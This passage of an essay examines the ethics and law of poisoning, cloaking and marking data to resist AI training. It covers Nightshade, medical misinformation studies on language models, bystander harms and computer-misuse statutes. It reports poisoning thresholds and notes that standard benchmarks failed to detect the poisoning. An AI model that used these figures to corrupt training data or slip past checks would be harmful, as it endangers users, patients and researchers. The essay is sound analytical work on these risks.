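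The investment firm a16z, which backs AI companies, suggests an even simpler remedy in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*. Publishers can keep their material offline or put it behind a paywall, but once they make it public, it argues, others are free to learn from it.

An illustrator needs a public portfolio to find clients, and Bozenhard adds that artists rely on the largest platforms for exposure and can't easily switch to smaller ones. Withdrawing from the web would seriously harm her livelihood, so it isn't a reasonable alternative to defending her work. A parent with family photos can simply not publish them, which is a milder remedy than poisoning and works better than any cloaking tool.

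Brunton and Nissenbaum make a similar case about data collection in general in *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, using the example of an ordinary city dweller recorded by cameras in her hallway, in her lift and at the cash machine. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a review of their book *Obfuscation* for Issues in Science and Technology, Neil Chilson replies that if people lose a lot by refusing to share data, sharing it must bring large benefits, and people have to make trade-offs. His reply works for a free service funded by its users' data. It is much less convincing for an illustrator with her own website, because she gets the benefits of publishing from her clients and readers and nothing from the company that trains on her work.

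Necessity also applies to the choice between alterations. If a cloak would stop a forger, she has no need to damage anyone's model.

### When the defence will probably fail

Hönig and colleagues, among others, have shown that a determined trainer can bypass most of these protections. This matters because a harm that achieves nothing can't be necessary. But the less harm an attempt does, the lower its chance of success can be. If a cloak has a one-in-ten chance of stopping a forger and hurts nobody when it fails, the illustrator risks only some time and a little picture quality. She would need much better odds to justify a method that might damage a model other people use.

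Damaging poison also takes effect only after the trainer has taken the pictures and trained on them, so it can't prevent that use. The Encyclopedia describes a parallel case in which a man has already swallowed a fatal dose and could kill his poisoner, but doing so wouldn't save him. To count as defence, the illustrator's poison has to discourage later takings, by this trainer or by others. That is possible, and Nightshade's developers hope for it, but nobody has yet shown that a company bought licences because of poison.

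Some philosophers think people may sometimes resist even when resistance is hopeless. Daniel Statman imagines a man surrounded by killers. The man can shoot one or two of them but can't escape. Statman considers it absurd to forbid him to shoot, and suggests that the man defends his honour by fighting back. Others see such resistance as a fitting protest. Smart (2021) observes in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* that altering data can also be expressive. Members of London's Dazzle Club walk through the city in makeup designed to confuse face recognition, mainly to protest against police use of it.

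Honour and protest are better reasons for altering pictures openly than for doing it in secret. Everyone who passes the Dazzle Club can see the makeup, but if an illustrator hides poison in her pictures and tells nobody, a trainer who filters it out automatically won't know that she objected.

### Marked banknotes and a locked box

Even liable people are liable only to a limited amount of harm. McMahan calls this limit narrow proportionality. For example, it would be wrong to kill someone to stop her from slapping you, although she has no right to slap you. Wide proportionality is a much stricter test for harm to people who aren't liable at all, such as bystanders. The effects of the alterations on such people are a large subject of their own, so the comparisons here are mainly about the trainer.

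A model trained on marked pictures works as well as it would have without the marks. Marking is like a bank recording the serial numbers of its notes. A robber can still spend them, and if the police trace him, he can't complain that the bank harmed him. The illustrator hardly needs the self-defence argument here, because she can mark her pictures without harming anyone, liable or not.

The comparison fails when she uses the mark as evidence. A recorded banknote in a suspect's wallet is the same note that left the bank, but a mark in a model is a statistical bias, and a badly designed test may find one in a model that never saw her pictures. An innocent trainer could then be accused. A positive test also proves only that the trainer used the pictures, not that using them was wrong, whereas everyone agrees that robbing banks is wrong. Some marks also plant a secret response in the model. This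 is harmless if the response is a random label for a picture of noise, but a mark with a more noticeable effect would need a stronger justification.

Cloaking is more like locking a box. People may lock up their property even against visitors who would never steal, because a lock only keeps it from those who have no claim to it. An unlearnable example in a large training set comes close to this, because it leaves the trainer roughly as well off as if the picture had not been included.

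But a thief can see a lock, while a cloaked picture looks unprotected. A closer comparison might be a jeweller who puts glass copies in the window. The forger takes the cloaked picture, pays for the fine-tuning and gets a generator that paints in the wrong style. He has lost some time and money, which seems well within the harm he is liable to, since he was trying to sell imitations of the artist's work. A student who trains a small classifier only on unlearnable examples loses more, because her program fails and she may never find out why. Unlike a lock, cloaking can also give people false information, since a face recogniser trained on cloaked photos may put another person's name to Alice's face.

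### The spring gun

By June 1967, people had been breaking into Bertha Briney's empty farmhouse in Iowa for ten years. That month, she and her husband Edward tied a shotgun to an iron bed inside and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. A month later, Marvin Katko went in to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the shot blew away much of his lower leg. Katko pleaded guilty to larceny, paid a $50 fine and sued the Brineys. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971).

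The court accepted that owners may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure unless the intruder threatens someone's safety. It also quoted a standard legal reference work's rule that an owner can't do with a mechanical device what he would have no right to do in person. Iowa has since made it a crime to set a spring gun that could cause serious injury, under the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2026).

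Like a spring gun, damaging poison is a hidden device that its owner sets in advance and that works the same way whoever triggers it. In one of the older cases the court cited, a spring gun killed a policeman when he opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop. The motives can be similar too. Edward Briney said he set his gun "because I was mad and tired of being tormented", and many artists would sympathise.

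The biggest difference is that poisoning physically injures no one. The court based its decision on the value of human life and limb, and a generator that draws cats for "dog" threatens neither, so the decision doesn't show that poisoning is excessive. A trainer can also test its data and return to an older model, whereas a burglar can't undo a gunshot wound. A single poisoned picture does very little, but in tests on small model updates, about a hundred were enough to corrupt what the model drew for a word. One artist could supply that many, so she can't always say that other people caused most of the damage.

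In another respect, the poisoner has a weaker defence than the Brineys. Katko broke into a boarded-up house, while an illustrator keeps her website open and wants people to visit it.

The rule about mechanical devices is more useful than the verdict. If a company's buyer came to her studio, the illustrator could refuse to sell or show him a doctored picture, but she couldn't follow him back to the office and change the weights of the company's model. Poisoning lets her change the weights by means of a doctored picture. Someone who thinks the trainer is responsible for the damage because it took the picture will call this reasonable force, while someone who looks at what she intended will call it remote sabotage. Her intention matters because Nightshade, unlike a cloak, is meant to change what the model does for people who have never heard of her.

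One starting point for judging proportionate damage is how much the company spent on training with the illustrator's work. If it spends $50 million training a generator on five billion pictures (both figures are invented), that is one cent per picture, or $2 for her 200 paintings. The limit should be higher if the training costs her thousands in lost commissions. But a generator trained only on other artists' paintings of forests would compete with her almost as well, so most of that loss doesn't come from the use of her work. A large group of artists acting together has a much stronger claim, because the company couldn't do without their combined work.

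Not every legal tradition weighs the aggressor's loss so carefully. In a later article, Steinhoff discusses the German legal principle that "Right need not yield to Wrong" and criticises a writer who changes her test of proportionality to rule out the defence of property. Even under the German principle, a defender may have to give way for the sake of innocent people, and harm to them needs a separate justification.

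### Does altered data deceive?

In *Obfuscation* (2015), Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum defend people who add misleading data to frustrate data collectors. One example is TrackMeNot, a program Nissenbaum helped develop, which hides a person's real searches among many fake ones. They consider four objections, all of which apply in some form to altered training data.

The most serious objection is that obfuscation is dishonest. Brunton and Nissenbaum concede that it is a kind of lying, but think a legitimate aim can justify it if the means are also acceptable. Chilson wishes they had asked whether all obfuscation is lying, since sending a false signal seems different from sending a genuine one that misleads.

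Given his distinction, the objection is much stronger against false text than against altered pictures. Nobody who looks at a Nightshade picture and reads its caption is misled about what it shows. The trainer wrongly assumes that the picture is an ordinary file, but the illustrator never said so. Poison Fountain, by contrast, serves text and code with deliberate errors, as *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes. A programmer who copies that code has been misled in the ordinary sense.

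Hidden changes to data can also mislead people who use the resulting model. In the student paper *The Technical and Ethical Implications of Protecting Datasets from Generative AI Training*, Barber worries that users and developers who build on a model won't know about the alterations, and that this could erode trust in online information. A company's customers have better grounds to complain that nobody warned them than the company does if it trained on the data without asking.

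Critics also accuse obfuscators of waste. TrackMeNot sends its fake searches to other people's servers, and Chilson argues that the owner of a resource normally judges whether somebody is wasting it. This objection is stronger against TrackMeNot than against the illustrator, who puts files on her own site and sends them to nobody. A crawler's operator who wastes money on those files chose to fetch them.

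Obfuscators are accused of free riding because they enjoy a service while others supply the data that funds it. Brunton and Nissenbaum ask whether the tool is free for everyone to use and whether it leaves other people no worse off. Glaze and Nightshade are free, but a forger who fails to copy a protected artist may turn to an unprotected one. Brunton and Nissenbaum would mainly blame the forger for that. Chilson thinks they should have asked what would happen if everybody obfuscated, because the service might then disappear. An artist who would be glad to see image generators disappear can accept that result, but one who poisons her own pictures while using a generator trained on other people's has no good answer to the objection.

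The last objection is that obfuscation pollutes data. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that we protect rivers because we already agree that clean water matters, and that anyone who wants the same protection for a dataset must show that it deserves it. They accept that a public health database might deserve it. A company's private collection of scraped paintings has a much weaker claim, though some collections, such as LAION-5B, are public and also used by researchers.

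### Would a notice help?

A data holder can answer much of the dishonesty objection by announcing that she has altered some of her files, as the programmers in *CoProtector* would. She needn't say which files or reveal the key to a mark. But the notice has to reach the trainer. Someone who downloads a list of image URLs two years later won't see a sentence at the bottom of a web page, so the notice would have to be machine-readable and preferably travel with the file. Even then, it may never reach the users of a model whose trainer ignored it.

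A notice that her pictures are poisoned helps an artist who wants companies to leave them alone, and she loses little by posting it. The notice might prompt a forger to clean the pictures first, but detectors can already find most cloaks without it. If she hopes that a company will unknowingly train on the poison and suffer for it, a notice would defeat her purpose. Her plan then depends on secrecy, which makes it harder to call defensive.

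The Brineys had put up "no trespass" signs but no warning about the gun. According to the legal reference work that the court quoted, a warning wouldn't have given them the right to use it, because it wouldn't have made the harm any less excessive. The same applies to data poisoning. A trainer who ignores a clear notice has less to complain about and can hardly claim good faith, but the damage must still be proportionate to the wrong.

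## Harm to people other than the trainer

The people who use a trainer's model never saw any notice and took nothing, so the stricter proportionality test for bystanders applies to them. *Data Leverage* points out that poisoning a technology company's data generally hurts the company by making its product worse for other users. For example, an image generator that draws cats when asked for dogs does its maker very little harm until customers ask for dogs.

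If an artist poisons her pictures in the hope of angering the company's customers, their bad experience is part of her method. Many moral philosophers think it is harder to justify harming bystanders as a means to an end than harming them as a side effect. This objection does not apply to an artist who hopes the company will find her altered pictures and discard them before it releases anything.

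### Holiday photos and hospital scans

In *Ethics of Adversarial Machine Learning and Data Poisoning* (2023), Adomaitis and Oak compare people who alter data to defeat face recognition with people who alter data that would train medical models. They conclude that privacy can justify the first practice but not the second, because of its collateral damage.

Their case rests partly on the fact that people change their minds. Schöttner (2026), in *Data Poisoning as Resistance*, a set of slides for a computing ethics course, quotes their premise that the "right to privacy includes the right to change privacy preferences". Someone who happily posted her photos in 2010 may object to what companies do with them now. They also argue that people who poison data to protect privacy are often responding to earlier misuse rather than starting the conflict. Finally, they appeal to purpose limitation, the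 principle that data collected for one purpose shouldn't be used for an unrelated one.

That principle separates the two cases. Alice posted her holiday photos for her friends, and a company that sells face searches to the police uses them for something else. A hospital scan that helps to train a diagnostic program stays much closer to its original purpose, and a worse program would harm patients. In Harvard Magazine's *AI and Adversarial Attacks*, the computer scientist Yaron Singer takes a similar view of adding noise to pictures. He says it isn't unethical in itself, because the ethics depend on how it is used, and that hiding one's own photos from face recognition is a form of self-protection.

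Face cloaks can also harm bystanders. Suppose Alice has cloaked her photos with Fawkes, and the police use face recognition to identify her from a shop's security video. If the cloak works, the system returns the name of somebody else who resembles her, and the police may question that person. Face recognition produces false matches even without cloaks, and police who arrest someone because of a single match are mostly to blame for the result. Still, Alice has made a false match more likely. The cloak also protects her less than she may think, since Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that newer recognisers can identify people despite older cloaks. Cloaking still seems justified against a company that can identify millions of people without their consent, but the case is closer than it first appears.

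The medical verdict has a different weakness. Patients have at least as much reason to want privacy as people with holiday photos. *Navigating the unseen peril* (Maertens, Brykman and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 63% of patients objected to the use of their data for AI. Not every medical model helps patients, either. An insurer might train one on scans to find people it would rather not cover, and it is hard to see why a patient owes that insurer clean data. Conversely, a face recogniser might help to find a missing child. What a model does and who relies on it matter more than whether it is medical.

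Poisoning is rarely a sensible way for a patient to resist AI training on her scans. The hospital makes and keeps the scans, so she would have to tamper with her own medical record, which her doctors use. Refusing consent is safer for her and harms nobody else.

### What false medical text did to language models

The best-known evidence of medical harm comes from a 2025 study of language models in *Nature Medicine*. Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of the Pile training collection with false medical articles and trained models on the result. According to AMPLYFI's *Data Poisoning* (2025), a blog post by a market research company, replacing 0.001% was enough to do damage.

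In the test at that level, the team replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, using about 2,000 articles that a language model wrote for $5. The trained models produced 4.8% more harmful content than models trained on the clean collection. This increase is measurable, but much too small to mean that a chatbot would generally give dangerous advice. The corrupted models also did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those would not have noticed the poisoning.

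AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government digest of the study, says that such models "could compromise patient safety". The experiment did not show such harm, since it measured what models wrote and not what happened to any patient. Carew, who summarised the study for physicians on the site JournalFeed, notes that the team used only one training dataset.

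The study's articles were fluent, false and about medicine, so it is more relevant to resistance that shares these properties. Poison Fountain's false pages have some of them, as would a health journalist's article in ShieldFont, which swaps words regardless of subject, even in a sentence about a dose. The study is less relevant to an illustrator's altered paintings of forests, which have none of these properties.

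### Nightshade among the X-rays

Maertens and colleagues, who include specialists in radiology, cancer and computer security, fear that medical images altered with a tool like Nightshade could get into shared collections. They note that many public repositories accept images from anyone, and that changes too faint for a radiologist to see could make a diagnostic program fail. They recommend that repositories check for such changes.

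They report no case of this happening. They argue by analogy with image generators, but overstate Nightshade's effect on them. They write that 300 Nightshade images will corrupt a generator entirely. In the original tests, that many corrupted the output for one word and closely related words but left most other concepts intact. The result also may not carry over to a diagnostic program, which sorts scans into a few classes rather than drawing pictures from captions.

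It is also unclear how an artist's work would end up among the scans. Repositories vary widely in how carefully they check submissions. Experts at the Cancer Imaging Archive inspect every submitted collection, but even a cursory check would catch a painting. Poisoned art is more likely to have an effect indirectly, because developers often start from a network pretrained on ordinary pictures and fine-tune it on scans. Whether poisoned images in the pretraining data would affect a diagnosis after fine-tuning is an open question.

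*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 security studies and reports that 100 to 500 poisoned items can compromise medical AI, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. Those figures come from laboratory tests, many of which used general image collections such as CIFAR and ImageNet instead of medical scans. The success rate is the share of inputs *containing a trigger* that made the model misbehave. As in the 250-document study, somebody has to present the trigger to cause the misbehaviour, and an artist who only wants to keep their work out of training has no reason to do that in a hospital.

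Abtahi and colleagues then describe eight attacks on hospitals, which they say are projections and "not documented incidents". In one, somebody with access to a hospital's image archive adds 250 to 300 altered X-rays, and a program begins to miss pneumonia in certain groups of patients. Nearly all the scenarios involve insiders, rival institutions or governments.

Carelessly prepared data has a worse record so far than deliberately poisoned data. Maertens and colleagues describe a University of Cambridge review of more than 400 tools for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images. Even without sabotage, none was fit for clinical use, mainly because of poor datasets, flawed methods and the risk of bias.

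### People who act on the answer

Whether a false statement in the training data hurts a user depends on how it affects the model's output. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight language models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 per country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

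They then had each model play a game. A program held eight cards with the names of cities and had to pick the capital by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four particular cities. The poisoned models led the program to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements did. Most decisions were correct even though the poisoned models had learned the falsehood almost perfectly.

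The models also made mistakes with no obvious connection to the poison. After poisoning, Google's Gemma 2 led the program to the right capital 61.7% of the time, compared with 88.1% after truthful training, and most of the extra errors were cities that nobody had planted. Some models that still gave the right answer when asked directly also played worse. A user who confirms one fact therefore can't conclude that the model's advice on the same subject is sound.

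Their second test used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed with other text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. It mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions hadn't mentioned arson.

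The passages made up 1.76% of the training text, a far larger share than any protester could supply to a big developer. The test therefore shows what false text does once a model has learned it, not how easily a protester could get a model to learn it. Users may also find such claims hard to spot. According to *Generative AI and health misinformation*, language models often support false health claims with causal explanations in scientific-sounding language, which makes the claims more plausible and easier to remember.

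Poisoned image generators put users at less risk. Someone who asks for a dog and gets a cat can see the mistake, and loses a minute or part of a monthly fee.

### People who can't see the picture

If poisoned pictures made image-description programs worse, blind users would be among the people most dependent on the descriptions and among the last to discover the errors, because they can't compare a description with the picture. There seems to be no published test of whether Nightshade has this effect. It might, because a program that trains on pictures with a cat's features and the caption "dog" could learn to call cats dogs. But toolmakers compute their perturbations to mislead the feature extractors of image generators, and description programs often use different extractors, which the perturbations may not mislead.

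Altered pictures can also mislead models that are already trained, so a blind visitor to the illustrator's site might hear a picture of a dog described as a cat. The illustrator can prevent this by writing a description into the page's code, where screen readers look for it. This doesn't weaken the poisoning, since dataset compilers often take their captions from the same place and Nightshade needs truthful ones. ShieldFont's users have no such easy remedy for the false words in their source code.

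### Researchers and small developers

Academic researchers often use open datasets because they can't afford to collect their own. Poison that spoils a dataset like LAION-5B therefore harms people who study bias in image generators as well as companies that sell them. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) shows how seriously some researchers take this risk. For the study, they built misleading datasets to test whether AI systems that carry out research would accept them, but kept the files off the public internet. They put the files behind a password and wrote a special program to feed them to the AI systems, which made the experiment less realistic. The paper says nobody should carry out such poisoning "under any circumstances".

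An artist who poisons her own pictures on her own site never offered them to science. A researcher who trains on them after she has refused is like any other trainer, though with a better reason. Uploading false records to a repository that invites contributions from scientists is worse, because other scientists rely on an implicit promise that the records are genuine.

Cost is only part of what makes it hard for small developers to clean their data. At the hypothetical price used earlier, a hundredth of a cent per picture, checking 100,000 pictures would cost $10. But small developers also lack knowledge and staff. They may never have heard of Nightshade, and LightShed's code is available only for research. If a model is damaged, retraining it takes a much larger share of a hobbyist's budget than of Google's.

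Developers with small training sets are also easier to harm, because 200 poisoned pictures count for far more in a small set than among billions. The same pictures therefore do the most damage to the developers who took the least and are least able to defend themselves. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* raises the same concern about hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose models often train on narrower data with fewer checks. The article gives no example of actual harm, and pictures from the web have fewer ways into narrow data. Even so, the greater effect on small training sets is awkward for artists whose dispute is with the largest companies.

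### The mushroom app

Imagine an illustrator who posts 150 pictures of chanterelles, which are edible, after treating them with a damaging poison that gives them the features of death caps, which can kill. A public dataset lists the pictures with their captions. Two years later, a charity uses the dataset to train a free app that helps people to identify mushrooms. She would gladly have given the charity her originals. The app tells somebody that a death cap is a chanterelle. (Nobody has tested Nightshade on an app like this, so assume for the sake of argument that it works.)

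The illustrator didn't foresee the app, but she knew that her pictures would reach people she had never met, because the poison can't work otherwise. She also chose a subject on which a mistake can be fatal, whereas making her forests look like cakes would at worst have produced an odd picture.

How much the dataset's compilers are to blame depends on what they discarded. If her site carried a machine-readable warning and they copied the captions without it, they removed the only thing that could have protected the charity. Repackaging makes this worse. Maertens and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein" datasets for collections assembled from older ones and released under new names, after which no one can tell where an item came from. If she posted no warning, the compilers are responsible for taking the pictures without asking, but hardly for the poisoning.

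Despite its good intentions, the charity bears the largest share of responsibility. It had the last chance to prevent the harm, and it alone knew what the pictures were for. It trusted captions from strangers on the internet as guidance on what is safe to eat, so an amateur forager's honest mistake could have had the same result. The charity could have tested the app before release on photographs that an expert had identified, including many of death caps.

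The illustrator still bears some responsibility. One person's blame doesn't necessarily lessen another's, and the victim's family could reasonably hold both of them to account. The family would have little or no complaint against her if she had used a style cloak or a mark, or had poisoned a harmless subject and said so on the page.

One of Adomaitis and Oak's premises also counts against damaging poison in this case. If people have a right to change their minds about their data, they have an interest in being able to consent later. The illustrator can still send her clean originals to a project she likes if she hears of it, but she can't withdraw the altered copies.

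### Do trainers owe their users checked data?

A defender of poisoning can reply that whoever releases a model has a duty to its users to make sure the training data has been checked. The web was full of errors, jokes and fraud long before Nightshade. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that attackers can feasibly insert text into training data through public comment sections, and developed a way to estimate how much of it survives the trainers' filters. Developers have to guard against such attackers whether or not any artists poison their work. On this view, a company that sells a medical chatbot trained on unchecked web pages can't blame an illustrator when the chatbot fails.

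The reply is convincing where reasonable checks would have caught the problem. The charity could have tested its app on real mushrooms, and a company that releases a generator without testing the prompt "dog" is solely to blame if that prompt fails.

Any defence of poisoning that relies on developers checking their models is weaker where those checks would have failed. Standard benchmarks did not detect the poison in the study by Alber, Yang and colleagues. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* likewise found that medical models fine-tuned on poisoned examples scored about as well as clean ones. After Tian and Rizoiu taught a model false capitals, it scored only 0.31 percentage points lower on 14,042 general questions than a model trained on true ones, a difference that chance could explain. Finding the poison later doesn't fully solve the problem,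 because further training on the truth restored their models' facts but not the decisions that depended on them.

A duty to check data can't require a trainer to find what nobody could reasonably find, and someone who designs an alteration to get past the checks can't easily blame the trainer for missing it. A bakery must inspect its flour, but that doesn't excuse a person who adds something inspectors can't detect. The reply therefore shifts most of the responsibility to the trainer when the poison is crude or openly announced, but much less when somebody has carefully hidden it.

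### How far the effects can be confined

The alterations differ greatly in whom they reach if they work as intended.

| Alteration | Effect on the trainer | Other people it may reach |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | A detectable trace, with no loss of quality | Other trainers, if a faulty test accuses them |
| Style cloak | Failed imitations of one artist | Users who ask for that artist's style |
| Face cloak | Wrong or missing matches | Strangers whom the system names instead |
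| Unlearnable examples | Little or nothing gained from the files | Researchers who train mostly on such files |
| Damaging poison | A worse product | Everyone who asks for the poisoned subject or related ones |

Marking comes closest to affecting only the trainer, if the data holder's test is sound. A style cloak also affects some of the model's users, but most of them wanted an imitation of the artist's work, and she has a grievance against at least some of them. Face cloaks and unlearnable examples can harm people who have done nothing to the data holder, though usually only a few.

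Damaging poison is the only kind that has to reach users, or at least threaten to, before it can hurt the trainer, but the holder has some control over the damage. She can avoid medicine, food, road signs and anything else that affects people's safety, and she can use misleading pictures instead of false text that a chatbot might repeat as fact. Cloudflare avoids the problem by filling its maze with accurate text. A holder can also poison a word that belongs to her, as in Shan's example of Disney and "Cinderella". Most of the people affected would then be asking for Disney's own character, although the tests on SDXL suggest that other fairy-tale princesses would probably come out wrong too.

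## What the law says

Whether training an AI on an artist's pictures without permission is illegal depends largely on where the training took place. Even if it was illegal, neither the American nor the British computer-misuse statute makes an exception for people who damage an infringer's system, so the legality of poisoning a picture is a separate question.

### Whether training needs permission

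In the United States, people may copy a protected work without permission if the copying is *fair use*. Courts decide this case by case, looking mainly at the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. When Williams (2026) reviewed the cases on 5 November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, courts had not settled whether AI training qualifies.

The first federal appeal court to rule sided with the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos. The memo writers took many of their questions from headnotes, which are summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters's legal database, Westlaw. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held on 29 September that this was not fair use, because ROSS used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and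 wanted to compete with Westlaw. The search engine returned only passages from judges' opinions and wrote nothing itself. Lawyers expect early disputes over whether the reasoning extends to generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for companies that had trained language models on books. One found that Anthropic's training was fair use but its library of pirated copies was not, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion. The other ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had presented too little evidence of harm. According to the law professor Contreras (2026), that judge thinks such training is usually *not* fair use. Unlike the first judge, he also counted competition from AI-generated books as harm even if those books don't infringe, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *Two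 Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is* fair use. An illustrator would need the second judge's view, because she mostly loses commissions rather than sales of the paintings that a company copied.

In a larger case in New York, OpenAI and its co-defendants have asked a judge to rule in their favour without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightholders, filed a brief opposing the request, arguing that a market for training licences already exists.

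The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining unless the rightholder opts out. Universities and other research organisations may mine for scientific research even if a rightholder has opted out. The Court of Justice has yet to decide whether the directive's mining rule covers generative models. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised, and held that the mining rule did not excuse the memorisation.

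British law is stricter on paper. Its mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies pictures in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a licence, but the company can train elsewhere. Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stable Diffusion because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court held that a model which doesn't store the pictures is not itself an "infringing copy", though it later allowed Getty to appeal on that point.

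### A Nightshade picture under American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. Its section 1030(a)(5)(A), in the official text published by GovInfo (2014), applies to anyone who

1. knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command,
2. as a result intentionally causes damage,
3. without authorisation,
4. to a protected computer, which in practice means any computer connected to the internet.

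The Act counts as damage anything that impairs the "integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Someone who suffers a loss of at least $5,000 in a year can also sue.

Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* that poisoning probably violates this section. Their example is a user who poisons an online service that retrains on user submissions, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when trolls taught it racist remarks. That user sends the poisoned data directly to the company's system, whereas an artist puts a file on her own website and the company's crawler fetches it.

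That difference doesn't necessarily defeat the first element, because her server sends the file to the crawler and she knows that crawlers visit. Intention is harder to prove. The Ninth Circuit's *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for juries, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant intentionally impaired something, so it isn't enough that she knew damage was possible. An artist who hoped that trainers would discard her pictures has a good defence, but if she boasted online that she was going to wreck Stable Diffusion, prosecutors could use that as evidence of intent.

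Lawyers could dispute whether data poisoning counts as damage. Siva Kumar and colleagues think that corrupting a model through its training data very likely does, whereas fooling a finished model doesn't, because the system stays intact. A generator that draws cats when asked for dogs has certainly become less reliable. But the artist's lawyer could reply that the trainer's own software changed the weights, working as its designers intended, on a file the trainer chose to collect. The lawyer could use the same facts to dispute that any damage was "without authorisation", especially if the page carried a machine-readable warning. Courts have not yet tested either argument.

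A prosecutor would also have to show that the artist's own pictures caused the damage. This would be very difficult if her 200 paintings were among five billion images, and easier if a small model failed on the one word she had poisoned. Together, these obstacles make a conviction unlikely, though a cautious lawyer wouldn't call Nightshade risk-free. Marking carries much less risk, because the model works as well as before and so isn't obviously impaired. The risk of a style cloak is somewhere in between, because it spoils a forger's fine-tuned model, but only for imitating her.

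### The same picture under British law

Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to do "any unauthorised act in relation to a computer" while knowing it is unauthorised. The person must either intend to impair the operation of a computer or program, hinder access to programs or data, or impair the reliability of data, or be reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years.

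This offence is wider than the American one in two ways that matter to the artist. Recklessness is enough, so she could commit the offence without wanting to harm a model, if she knew that she might and unreasonably took the risk. She also need not have a particular computer in mind, so not knowing whose crawler would collect her work would not help her. The reference to the reliability of data also fits poisoning better than the American definition of damage does, since a model's weights are data.

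Her best defence is that she did nothing unauthorised. She was entitled to put the file on her own site, and she never touched the trainer's computer. Prosecutors might answer with *DPP v Lennon*, a 2006 High Court decision about a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails. The court accepted that anyone with an email address consents to receiving emails, but held that this consent doesn't cover emails sent to disrupt the system. By analogy, a company that sends out a crawler consents to receiving web pages, but perhaps not poisoned ones.

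The analogy is imperfect, because Lennon sent the emails, whereas the artist waits for a crawler to visit her site. If she had asked crawlers to stay away, she can also argue that she tried to prevent the transfer. To be guilty, she would also have to know that her act was unauthorised, and it is hard to see how she could know this when lawyers don't know whether it is.

German law has an even closer provision. Schöttner lists data alteration and computer sabotage as possibly relevant offences. Data alteration is a poor fit for changes to one's own files. But computer sabotage extends to people who enter or transmit data intending to harm someone else, if this seriously disrupts data processing that is important to the victim. An artist who only wants to be left alone lacks that intention.

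### False text on somebody else's site

Someone who logs into a newspaper's archive with a stolen password and rewrites its articles to mislead a language model commits an offence in both countries. This is true even if no model ever trains on the articles, because the offence is against the newspaper's own system.

The law is less clear on false edits to an open encyclopedia or false comments on a forum, where the writer has permission to post but breaks the site's rules. American courts used to disagree about whether misusing permitted access was a crime. The Supreme Court largely settled the point in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, which concerned a policeman who took money to search a police database. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reasons. Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted that outcome.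 The ruling makes it unlikely that a forum user commits the Act's access offence merely by breaking the terms of service.

The damage offence doesn't depend on access, so a prosecutor could still argue that the false edit impaired the integrity of the encyclopedia's information. But that reading would make a great many ordinary lies on the internet federal crimes, so judges would probably look for a narrower one. The vandal is at greater risk under the British offence. An encyclopedia invites corrections, but under the reasoning in *Lennon* that invitation might not cover deliberate falsehoods meant to make its data unreliable. Compared with the artist, the vandal acts directly on someone else's computer and usually knows that its owner would object.

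### Contracts, property and carelessness

Three Monash University academics writing in Stuff say that poisoning would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. Those terms bind only people who have agreed to them, such as a subscriber who feeds a chatbot nonsense hoping to spoil its next version. An artist who has never opened an account has no contract with the AI company to break. She may have one with the platform that hosts her pictures, and that platform's rules may forbid harmful files.

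A trainer that has no contract with her could claim that she interfered with its property. The leading American case, *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), is fairly favourable to her. A former employee sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, and the Supreme Court of California held that this was not a trespass to the company's computers, because the emails neither damaged them nor impaired how they worked. Intel was really objecting to what the emails said. Poison that changes a model's behaviour looks more like impairment than an unwelcome email does, but the trainer would still have to explain why it may sue over a file that it copied uninvited.

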